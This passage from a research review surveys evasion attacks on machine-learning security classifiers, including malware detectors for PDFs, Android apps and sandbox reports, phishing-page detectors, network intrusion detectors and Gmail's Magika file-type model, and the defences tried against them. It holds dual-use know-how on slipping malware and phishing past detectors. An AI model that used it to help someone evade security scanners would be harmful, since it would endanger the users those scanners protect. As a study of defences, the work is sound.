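- Reverse Mimicry, which puts a malicious payload into a harmless PDF, defeated most of the detectors hardened on EvadeML. It also hides JavaScript in places that the structure-based detectors don't record, so some files got past detectors that used only conserved features.

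The custom attack also reduced robust accuracy to zero for a version of PDFRate-B that used only conserved features. But the full detector, hardened with those features held fixed, still caught 98% of the altered files. Holding them fixed during training can evidently help even against an attack that disguises them.

Some of these comparisons are less clear-cut than they look. MalGAN edits vectors, and Tong and colleagues count it as realizable only because adding objects to a PDF is easy. To save time, they also started from only 40 malicious files when hardening on EvadeML, whereas their general procedure attacks every malicious file in the training set, so the fragility may be partly due to too little variety in the training samples.

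Bostani and colleagues found a similar pattern on Android apps. They hardened neural networks with two realizable attacks, one by Pierazzi and colleagues that requires full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which requires none. On the DREBIN features, hardening with the full-knowledge attack gave 63.6% robust accuracy against that attack but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Hardening with JSMA, a feature-space attack that Grosse and colleagues had adapted for apps, gave 59.3% against the full-knowledge attack and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

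But realizable samples sometimes protect more broadly. On another, more compact set of Android features, hardening a network with EvadeDroid protected it well against both attacks. On film reviews, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on TextFooler samples raised robust accuracy against another synonym-swapping attack from 12.22% to 27.51%, while training on DeepWordBug samples raised it to only 19.57%. Training on one realistic attack probably helps more if the next attacker uses similar edits.

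Bostani and colleagues also disagree with Dyrmishi and colleagues about the effect of using more adversarial samples in training. Raising the share of altered malware often made the Bostani group's neural networks more robust, even though the samples came from feature-space attacks. Their study covers more than 1,000 models, but they fixed the random seed instead of repeating runs, so individual results could be due to chance. For one decision tree, robust accuracy fell from 58.1% to 18.8% and then rose to 49.2% as the training budget increased from 50 to 55 to 60 features.

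### Training only on feasible changes

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi et al., 2024) argues that developers should train on all the changes a real attacker could make, and on no others. Its system, AutoRobust, hardens a model used in a commercial antivirus product. The model reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, including the files it opened, the commands it executed and the system functions it looked up.

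Tsingenopoulos and colleagues first listed the changes that an attacker could make to such a report without breaking the malware. An attacker can add any kind of entry and replace most kinds, for example by using a different filename. The list excludes replacing system functions, which might break the program, and removing entries, which would require rewriting the source code. When a filename changes, AutoRobust changes it everywhere in the report.

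An attacker program then chooses which entries to change and how. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for evading the model. After each round of attacks, the developer retrains the model on original and altered reports. After 15 rounds, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a new attacker from scratch and tested it on reports they had held back. Using a new attacker is a sensible precaution, because the old one might simply have become stuck.

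The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with up to 1,000 or 2,000 changes. An average report has about 1,000 entries.

| Training | Malware or harmless, 1,000 | Malware or harmless, 2,000 | Which family, 1,000 | Which family, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8 | 80.2 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Gradient-based hardening | 72.2 | 71.8 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| AutoRobust | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

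Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99% throughout. Gradient-based hardening, which ignores what is feasible, achieved almost nothing here.

The paper also contains a theorem about guarantees. Suppose the attacker receives a reward of 1 for evading the model within a set number of steps and 0 otherwise. If the best possible attacker succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, its expected reward is

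0 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*

so the model is robust with probability *p* exactly when the best attacker's expected reward is 1 − *p*. This is correct, but it is close to a restatement of what the terms mean. It applies to the best possible attacker, and nobody knows whether the trained one comes close. If the trained attacker succeeds 1.6% of the time, the theorem tells us that *p* is at most 98.4%. It gives no lower limit.

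The near-zero success rates are still good evidence of robustness to the listed changes, since the same kind of attacker did very well against the original model. They provide little evidence about other changes, because the new attacker in the final test had the same options as the one used for hardening. The test therefore did not cover unfamiliar attacks like those that defeated Tong and colleagues' EvadeML-hardened detectors. A malware author with the source code could also remove behaviour from the report.

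AutoRobust edits the reports instead of the programs. Producing and running a new program for every change would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues checked a handful of cases by modifying the sandbox's monitoring software to reproduce the changes, and found that the malware still worked. The malware came from only three families and had no internet access during the analysis. A detector that handles hundreds of families may be harder to protect.

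### What hardening costs

Training on unrealizable samples can make a detector worse at catching ordinary malware. Hardening PDFRate-R on edited vectors stopped EvadeML completely, but the detector caught noticeably less ordinary malware at thresholds that flagged under 1.5% of harmless files. This is a serious drawback because security products usually need very few false alarms. The version hardened on EvadeML did not have this problem. For the detectors with yes-or-no features, holding the conserved features fixed avoided much of the loss.

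On Android malware, the loss depended heavily on the type of classifier. Bostani and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware a detector catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. The table gives F1 scores on unaltered apps, in percent. The last column refers to the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues.

| Classifier and features | Ordinary training | Hardened with PGD | Hardened with JSMA | Hardened with realizable samples |
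|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, DREBIN | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Linear, DREBIN | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Decision tree, DREBIN | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Neural network, compact features | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Linear, compact features | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| Decision tree, compact features | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |

Neural networks could be trained on the unrealizable samples with little loss of performance, while the linear classifiers lost up to about 20 points. A linear classifier has only one weight per feature, so a change that makes it flag an unrealizable sample also affects its scores for ordinary apps. Training on realizable samples caused little loss for any of the classifiers.

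The pattern did not hold on botnet traffic. For Virut, Dyrmishi and colleagues report that hardening on FENCE lowered the area under the curve (AUC) from 80.0% to 71.9%, while hardening on PGD lowered it only to 78.8%. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious sample higher than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) examined eight Android detectors, including three hardened by training on edited feature vectors. It introduced a feature-space attack for yes-or-no features that uses full knowledge of each detector. The table shows the attack's success rate at different limits on how many features it could change.

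| Detector | False alarms (%) | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 3.13 | 94.75 | 100 | 100 |
| AT-rFGSM, trained on one attack | 6.45 | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 |
| AT-MaxMA, trained on a mixture of attacks | 9.61 | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 |
| PAD-SMA, a mixture plus a detector of altered samples | 10.43 | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 |

Hardening made small changes much less effective but gave almost no protection when attackers could make unlimited changes. It also doubled or tripled the false alarms. In earlier tests, none of 15 attacks succeeded against PAD-SMA more than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on changes. A developer who relies on such tests can therefore greatly overestimate how well hardening has worked.

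Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not build any apps, so these figures don't measure how often working malware would evade detection. Some of the hardened detectors might do much better against real files, as DeepTrust did in the Android competition.

### Detectors that are robust by design

A developer can choose features that attackers can't freely alter, instead of training on examples of what attackers might do. Gimenez and colleagues proved that a monotonic classifier resists any number of edits if none of those edits can lower a feature. They tested this idea with their 40 hand-picked features and with the much larger EMBER set. They ran eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, against every detector, using 200 pieces of malware. In the table, robustness is the percentage of malware that none of the attacks got past the detector.

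| Features | Detector | AUC (%) | Robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hand-picked | Monotonic neural network | 69.0 | 100 |
| 40 hand-picked | Ordinary neural network | 89.9 | 100 |
| 40 hand-picked | Random forest | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| EMBER | Random forest | 96.2 | 81.0 |
| EMBER | Random forest, adversarial training | 97.6 | About 95 |
| EMBER, without features that attacks lowered | Random forest | 95.2 | 100 |

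The monotonic network is the only detector in the table that comes with a proof, but it is by far the worst at telling malware from harmless files. The ordinary network with the same 40 features did just as well against the attacks and much better on unaltered files. The proof still has value because a longer or cleverer attack might defeat the ordinary network. But choosing suitable features accounted for most of the measurable robustness to these attacks.

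Adversarial training gave the random forest slightly better accuracy than removing fragile features did, but left it somewhat easier to evade. Both methods used 1,033 adversarial examples.

Removing every feature that an attacker can lower may discard useful information. Suppose malware authors can replace one Windows function with an equivalent one. Each replacement lowers the first function's count by 1 and raises the second's by 1, so their sum stays the same. A detector can therefore safely use the sum, but not the first count alone.

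Gimenez and colleagues built a system called ERDALT that learns such combinations. Its first layer, *W*, multiplies the feature vector by a matrix of weights, and the layers after it are monotonic. Training penalizes *W* if any known edit lowers one of its outputs. If an attacker applies edits that change the features by *δ1*, *δ2* and so on up to *δn*, the outputs of the first layer change by

*Wδ1* + *Wδ2* + … + *Wδn*

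If no term in this sum has a negative entry, then neither does the sum, and the malware score cannot fall no matter how many edits the attacker makes.

The guarantee holds only if the developer knows every possible *δ* and training satisfies the condition for all of them. In the experiment, ERDALT learned from a limited set of examples and reached an AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0%. Adding adversarial training raised the robustness to 100% but lowered the AUC to 85.5%.

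## What attackers and deployed systems show

All the attacks in these tests came from researchers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence that criminals do anything similar. They first checked the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from an attacker computing gradients. They then turned to three case studies: a company's phishing detector, Facebook's spam detection and a hacking contest.

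### Phishing pages that a detector could not settle

The phishing detector uses deep learning to recognize pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022, about 9,000 phishing pages scored so close to the threshold that analysts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were out of distribution, meaning they differed from every sample in the training set. A tester who discards such samples would throw out most of the pages that this detector could not classify confidently.

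Apruzzese and colleagues attributed most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted, so phishers were not necessarily trying to make unusual pages.

They also released screenshots of 100 pages, chosen from the minority that did resemble the training data. Two researchers looked at these pages and tried to work out what had confused the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the results. The researchers counted 59 changes to the logo (such as blurring, stretching or omitting it), 41 to the company's name and 47 to other things, such as the cropping or the background. Some pages had more than one change. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used gradients, and they note that phishers have known these tricks for decades.

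A blurry logo on a phishing page could be a deliberate trick or just a badly saved image, and Yuan and colleagues point out that only the phisher could say which. Without access to the detector, they also couldn't check whether the change they noticed had lowered the score. They nevertheless take the pages as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. That conclusion depends on the attackers' intent, which a screenshot can't establish. It is safer to conclude that such pages occur and that a commercial detector handled them badly.

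The way the company collected the pages also affects which attacks appear among them. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar detector at a company referred to as Sigma. The detector blocks a page if its confidence that the page imitates a brand is very high, lets the page through if its confidence is low, and sends anything in between to a queue for analysts. A sample from such a queue leaves out the most successful evasions, because a page with a low enough score never reaches an analyst. If attackers push the score well past the threshold, as Biggio and Roli expect, their pages would not be in the sample.

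### Simple changes and computed ones

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided the queue problem by running research detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages they collected between July 2021 and July 2023. They examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that compare logos, 35% to 76% of the missed pages had visible changes, such as a different colour or a missing logo. The rest showed logos much like the real ones.

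Some of these lookalikes scored just below the detector's threshold, which Ji and colleagues say could indicate deliberate manipulation. This is weak evidence, because every missed page scores below the threshold, and a good copy of a logo usually won't score far below it. Phishers also had little reason to target research models. For two of the detectors, the most common visible difference was an outdated logo, which might only mean that someone copied an old version of the site.

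Ji and colleagues then altered logos themselves, making 13 kinds of visible changes and using several attacks that compute subtle ones. The table shows the percentage of pages with lookalike web addresses that two of the detectors flagged.

| Logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.7 | 23.9 |
| Subtle computed changes | 58.8 | 21.0 |
| Visible changes, all 13 kinds | 53.0 | 18.6 |
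| Logo removed | 11.4 | 0.8 |

On average, the visible changes did more damage than the computed ones, though some had little effect. Rotating the logo, for example, left Phishpedia's detection rate at 65.9%. Removing the logo did by far the most damage, and a test limited to subtle changes would not have included it.

### Fooling the person as well

A phisher whose page gets past the detector still has to persuade someone to type in a password, so large changes to the page may reduce the number of victims. Malware authors mostly don't have this problem.

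Yuan and colleagues ran two studies in which a total of 470 participants, who were told the study was about phishing, each judged 15 screenshots. Real phishing pages that were hard for the commercial detector to classify were easier for people to spot than ordinary phishing pages. The researchers also made four kinds of altered page that evaded their own detector. Three were about as convincing as ordinary phishing pages, but the fourth, which had added typing errors, was easier to recognize.

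Typing errors and a row of small images at the bottom of the page both fooled the detector, but the images deceived participants far more often. Participants recognized 83% to 87% of the pages with typing errors as phishing. With the images, they recognized 58% of short pages but only 27% of long ones, where they would have had to scroll down to see the alteration.

Draganovic and colleagues showed evasive phishing pages to 126 participants without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled almost everyone, even IT experts, while most participants recognized other pages as suspicious. Evasive phishing pages therefore vary in how well they still work for the attacker, and testers need people to measure this.

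### Layers and deadlines

Facebook's spam detector has four layers, each of which combines machine learning with other methods. The upper layers stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries to learn how the system responds. Deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach. The system's response is also delayed and reflects several layers, so spammers may not know what gave them away. Fooling the deep network in a laboratory doesn't show that an attack could get past the upper layers or overcome the lack of clear feedback.

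In the 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries, like counting changed features, therefore fails to measure the time people spend. Allagan and colleagues tried to include this time in their 2026 phishing study by measuring changes by how long they take.

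Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only three papers gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

Gmail receives too many attachments to run every malware scanner on every file, so it identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. It identifies types partly with Magika, a neural network that Google has published. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the file may go to a scanner that doesn't look for malicious PDFs.

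Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, used gradients to find how few bytes an attacker would have to change to mislead Magika. They first ignored whether the altered files would still work, and found that changing five bytes was enough in 90% of cases across 113 file types. When they required the files to stay valid, changing 13 bytes succeeded 90% of the time on each of seven common formats. The second test covered far fewer formats, but the results suggest that attackers need to change only a few more bytes when a file must stay valid.

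Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, so a 13-byte change affects nearly 1% of what it reads, even when the file is several megabytes.

Making Magika misclassify a file is only one step towards getting malware through Gmail. With Google's permission, Nasr and colleagues tested the whole pipeline by sending an altered malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. However, they had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus products already missed, and they had to get it past other file-type checks. One of the changes this required could stop some recipients' computers from opening the file. The test shows that the whole system could fail this way, but it doesn't measure how often, and the 90% figure applies to Magika alone.

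They then tried to defend Magika by training it on altered files, but its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training attack could change 10 bytes, and below 90% when it could change 15. For a service of Gmail's size, even a small loss of accuracy affects millions of users.

Their own defence instead scrambles the model's input with a secret key, so that attackers learn much less from studying the public version. Against this defence, an attacker with a lot of computing power who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has since added it to Gmail. It would not stop an attacker with full access to the system, and enough changes, even random ones, can still mislead the model.

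This fits an argument by Raff, Benaroch and Farris in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They observe that robust models are costly and less accurate, and suggest that other design choices may reduce the risk without these drawbacks.

Both sides of the dispute about evaluation can cite the Gmail study. Those who test small changes can point to a standard gradient-based attack, measured by the number of bytes changed, that exposed a serious weakness in a production system. Nasr and colleagues say that in this setting a real attacker should prefer such an attack to simpler modifications.

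But they agree with the critics that malware authors have no reason to keep the number of changed bytes low. They report it because a low number shows how fragile the model is, and because it lets them compare defences. The result mattered for security only because they kept the files valid and got one through the entire pipeline. Magika doesn't judge whether a file is harmful, so testing only the malware scanners would not have found the problem.

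### What outsiders can learn about a classifier

The attack on Gmail was easier because Google had published the model it was using. Many attacks in the research literature assume similar access, but a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry suggests that this assumption is often unrealistic. The survey asked who could see or change the data and models in the participants' projects. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers and compares them with what six well-known kinds of attack require, including evasion.

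All six were relevant in practice, but the research tended to overestimate what attackers can do. For example, evasion studies in which the attacker can only query the model often assumed far more queries than real systems would allow. The researchers still conclude that companies need defences, because some attacks need few queries.

The survey covered AI in general, so its results may not hold for security classifiers. Anyone can send an email to Gmail and see whether it arrives, but a system that monitors a company's internal network may give an outsider no response.

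*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) argues that outsiders cannot see a detector's scores or decisions, so they cannot use them to refine an attack. An attacker must also find traffic that produces the planned feature changes and remains malicious. In the paper's experiments, regularly retraining the detector on recent data made gradient-based attacks less effective, even when that data included no adversarial samples.

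They don't rule out evasion. They consider it most practical for attackers to build their own detector from similar data and hope that whatever fools it also fools the target. Attackers can also change the traffic at random, but the results are inconsistent. The Gmail case also shows the risk of relying on secrecy, since attackers could download the model.

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, the same two researchers, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), use gradient-based attacks to evaluate intrusion detectors. They still call full access to the model "highly unrealistic in real-world deployments", but they assume it because they expect a detector that withstands such a strong attacker to do even better against a weaker one.

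In tests of about 2,200 neural network configurations, networks with fewer layers were harder to fool, as were those with fewer features, down to about 30. A simple network designed this way resisted the attacks better than deeper networks trained adversarially.

The reasoning has the same gap as the earlier argument from inclusion, because the test leaves out real attackers who make larger changes. Some of the attacks may also have failed only because the search stalled, as it did for Biggio and colleagues.

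Dropping features also has a drawback. The smallest network's recall (roughly, the share of attacks it detects) fell from 99.9% with 30 features to 94.7% with 12, so more attacks got through without any disguise.

### Attacks that nobody has observed

It is tempting to conclude that if nobody has caught criminals computing gradients, testers can ignore attacks that use them. The evidence is too thin for this. Suppose the 100 phishing pages were a random sample of some larger group, and that the researchers would have recognized any page made with gradients. If a fraction *p* of the group were such pages, the chance of finding none among the 100 would be

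(1 − *p*)^100

The chance of finding none falls below 5% only when *p* is about 3% or more, so finding none is compatible with a share of 2%. The researchers also judged screenshots by eye, and many gradient-based attacks aim for changes that people don't notice. If the researchers could recognize only one such page in five, the chance of finding none would stay above 5% until *p* reached nearly 15%.

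Companies may also fail to recognize these attacks. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which only 5 of 28 organizations had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. The others might well have recorded a successful attack as an ordinary error. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and call for research on how to identify such attacks afterwards.

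Even with perfect records, we would learn only what attackers choose under present conditions. Apruzzese and colleagues expect attackers to take the cheapest route to their goal. Suppose a simple change costs a phisher $10 of work and a computed one costs $50. Phishers will use the simple change, and the computed one will never appear in the data. If a better detector raises the cost of the simple change to $60, they have a reason to switch, even though the computed change still costs $50.

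The lack of observed cases is still useful for deciding what to test first. If a detector fails when a logo is missing, its developer should fix that before worrying about subtle pixel changes. But a developer who has fixed the simple weaknesses can no longer rely on past attacks to predict the next ones.

### If rewriting malware becomes cheaper

Attackers' costs can also fall. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark, not computing an adversarial example.

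That is software engineering, which AI coding systems could make easier. If these systems can reliably rewrite malware and check that it still works, attackers could make large changes to every copy, and a cap on the number of changed features would be even less informative about them. The same systems could also help criminals without training in machine learning carry out published gradient-based attacks. Nasr and colleagues built their gradient-based attack by adapting a method other researchers had developed for attacking language models.

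If rewriting malware becomes easier, it becomes more important to test heavily altered but working malware, including samples unlike anything in the training data. If gradient-based attacks become easier, it becomes more important to search for small changes, at least where attackers can obtain the model or a good copy. The phishing pages that Apruzzese, Ji and their colleagues examined date from 2021 to 2023, so they don't show which method attackers would choose today.
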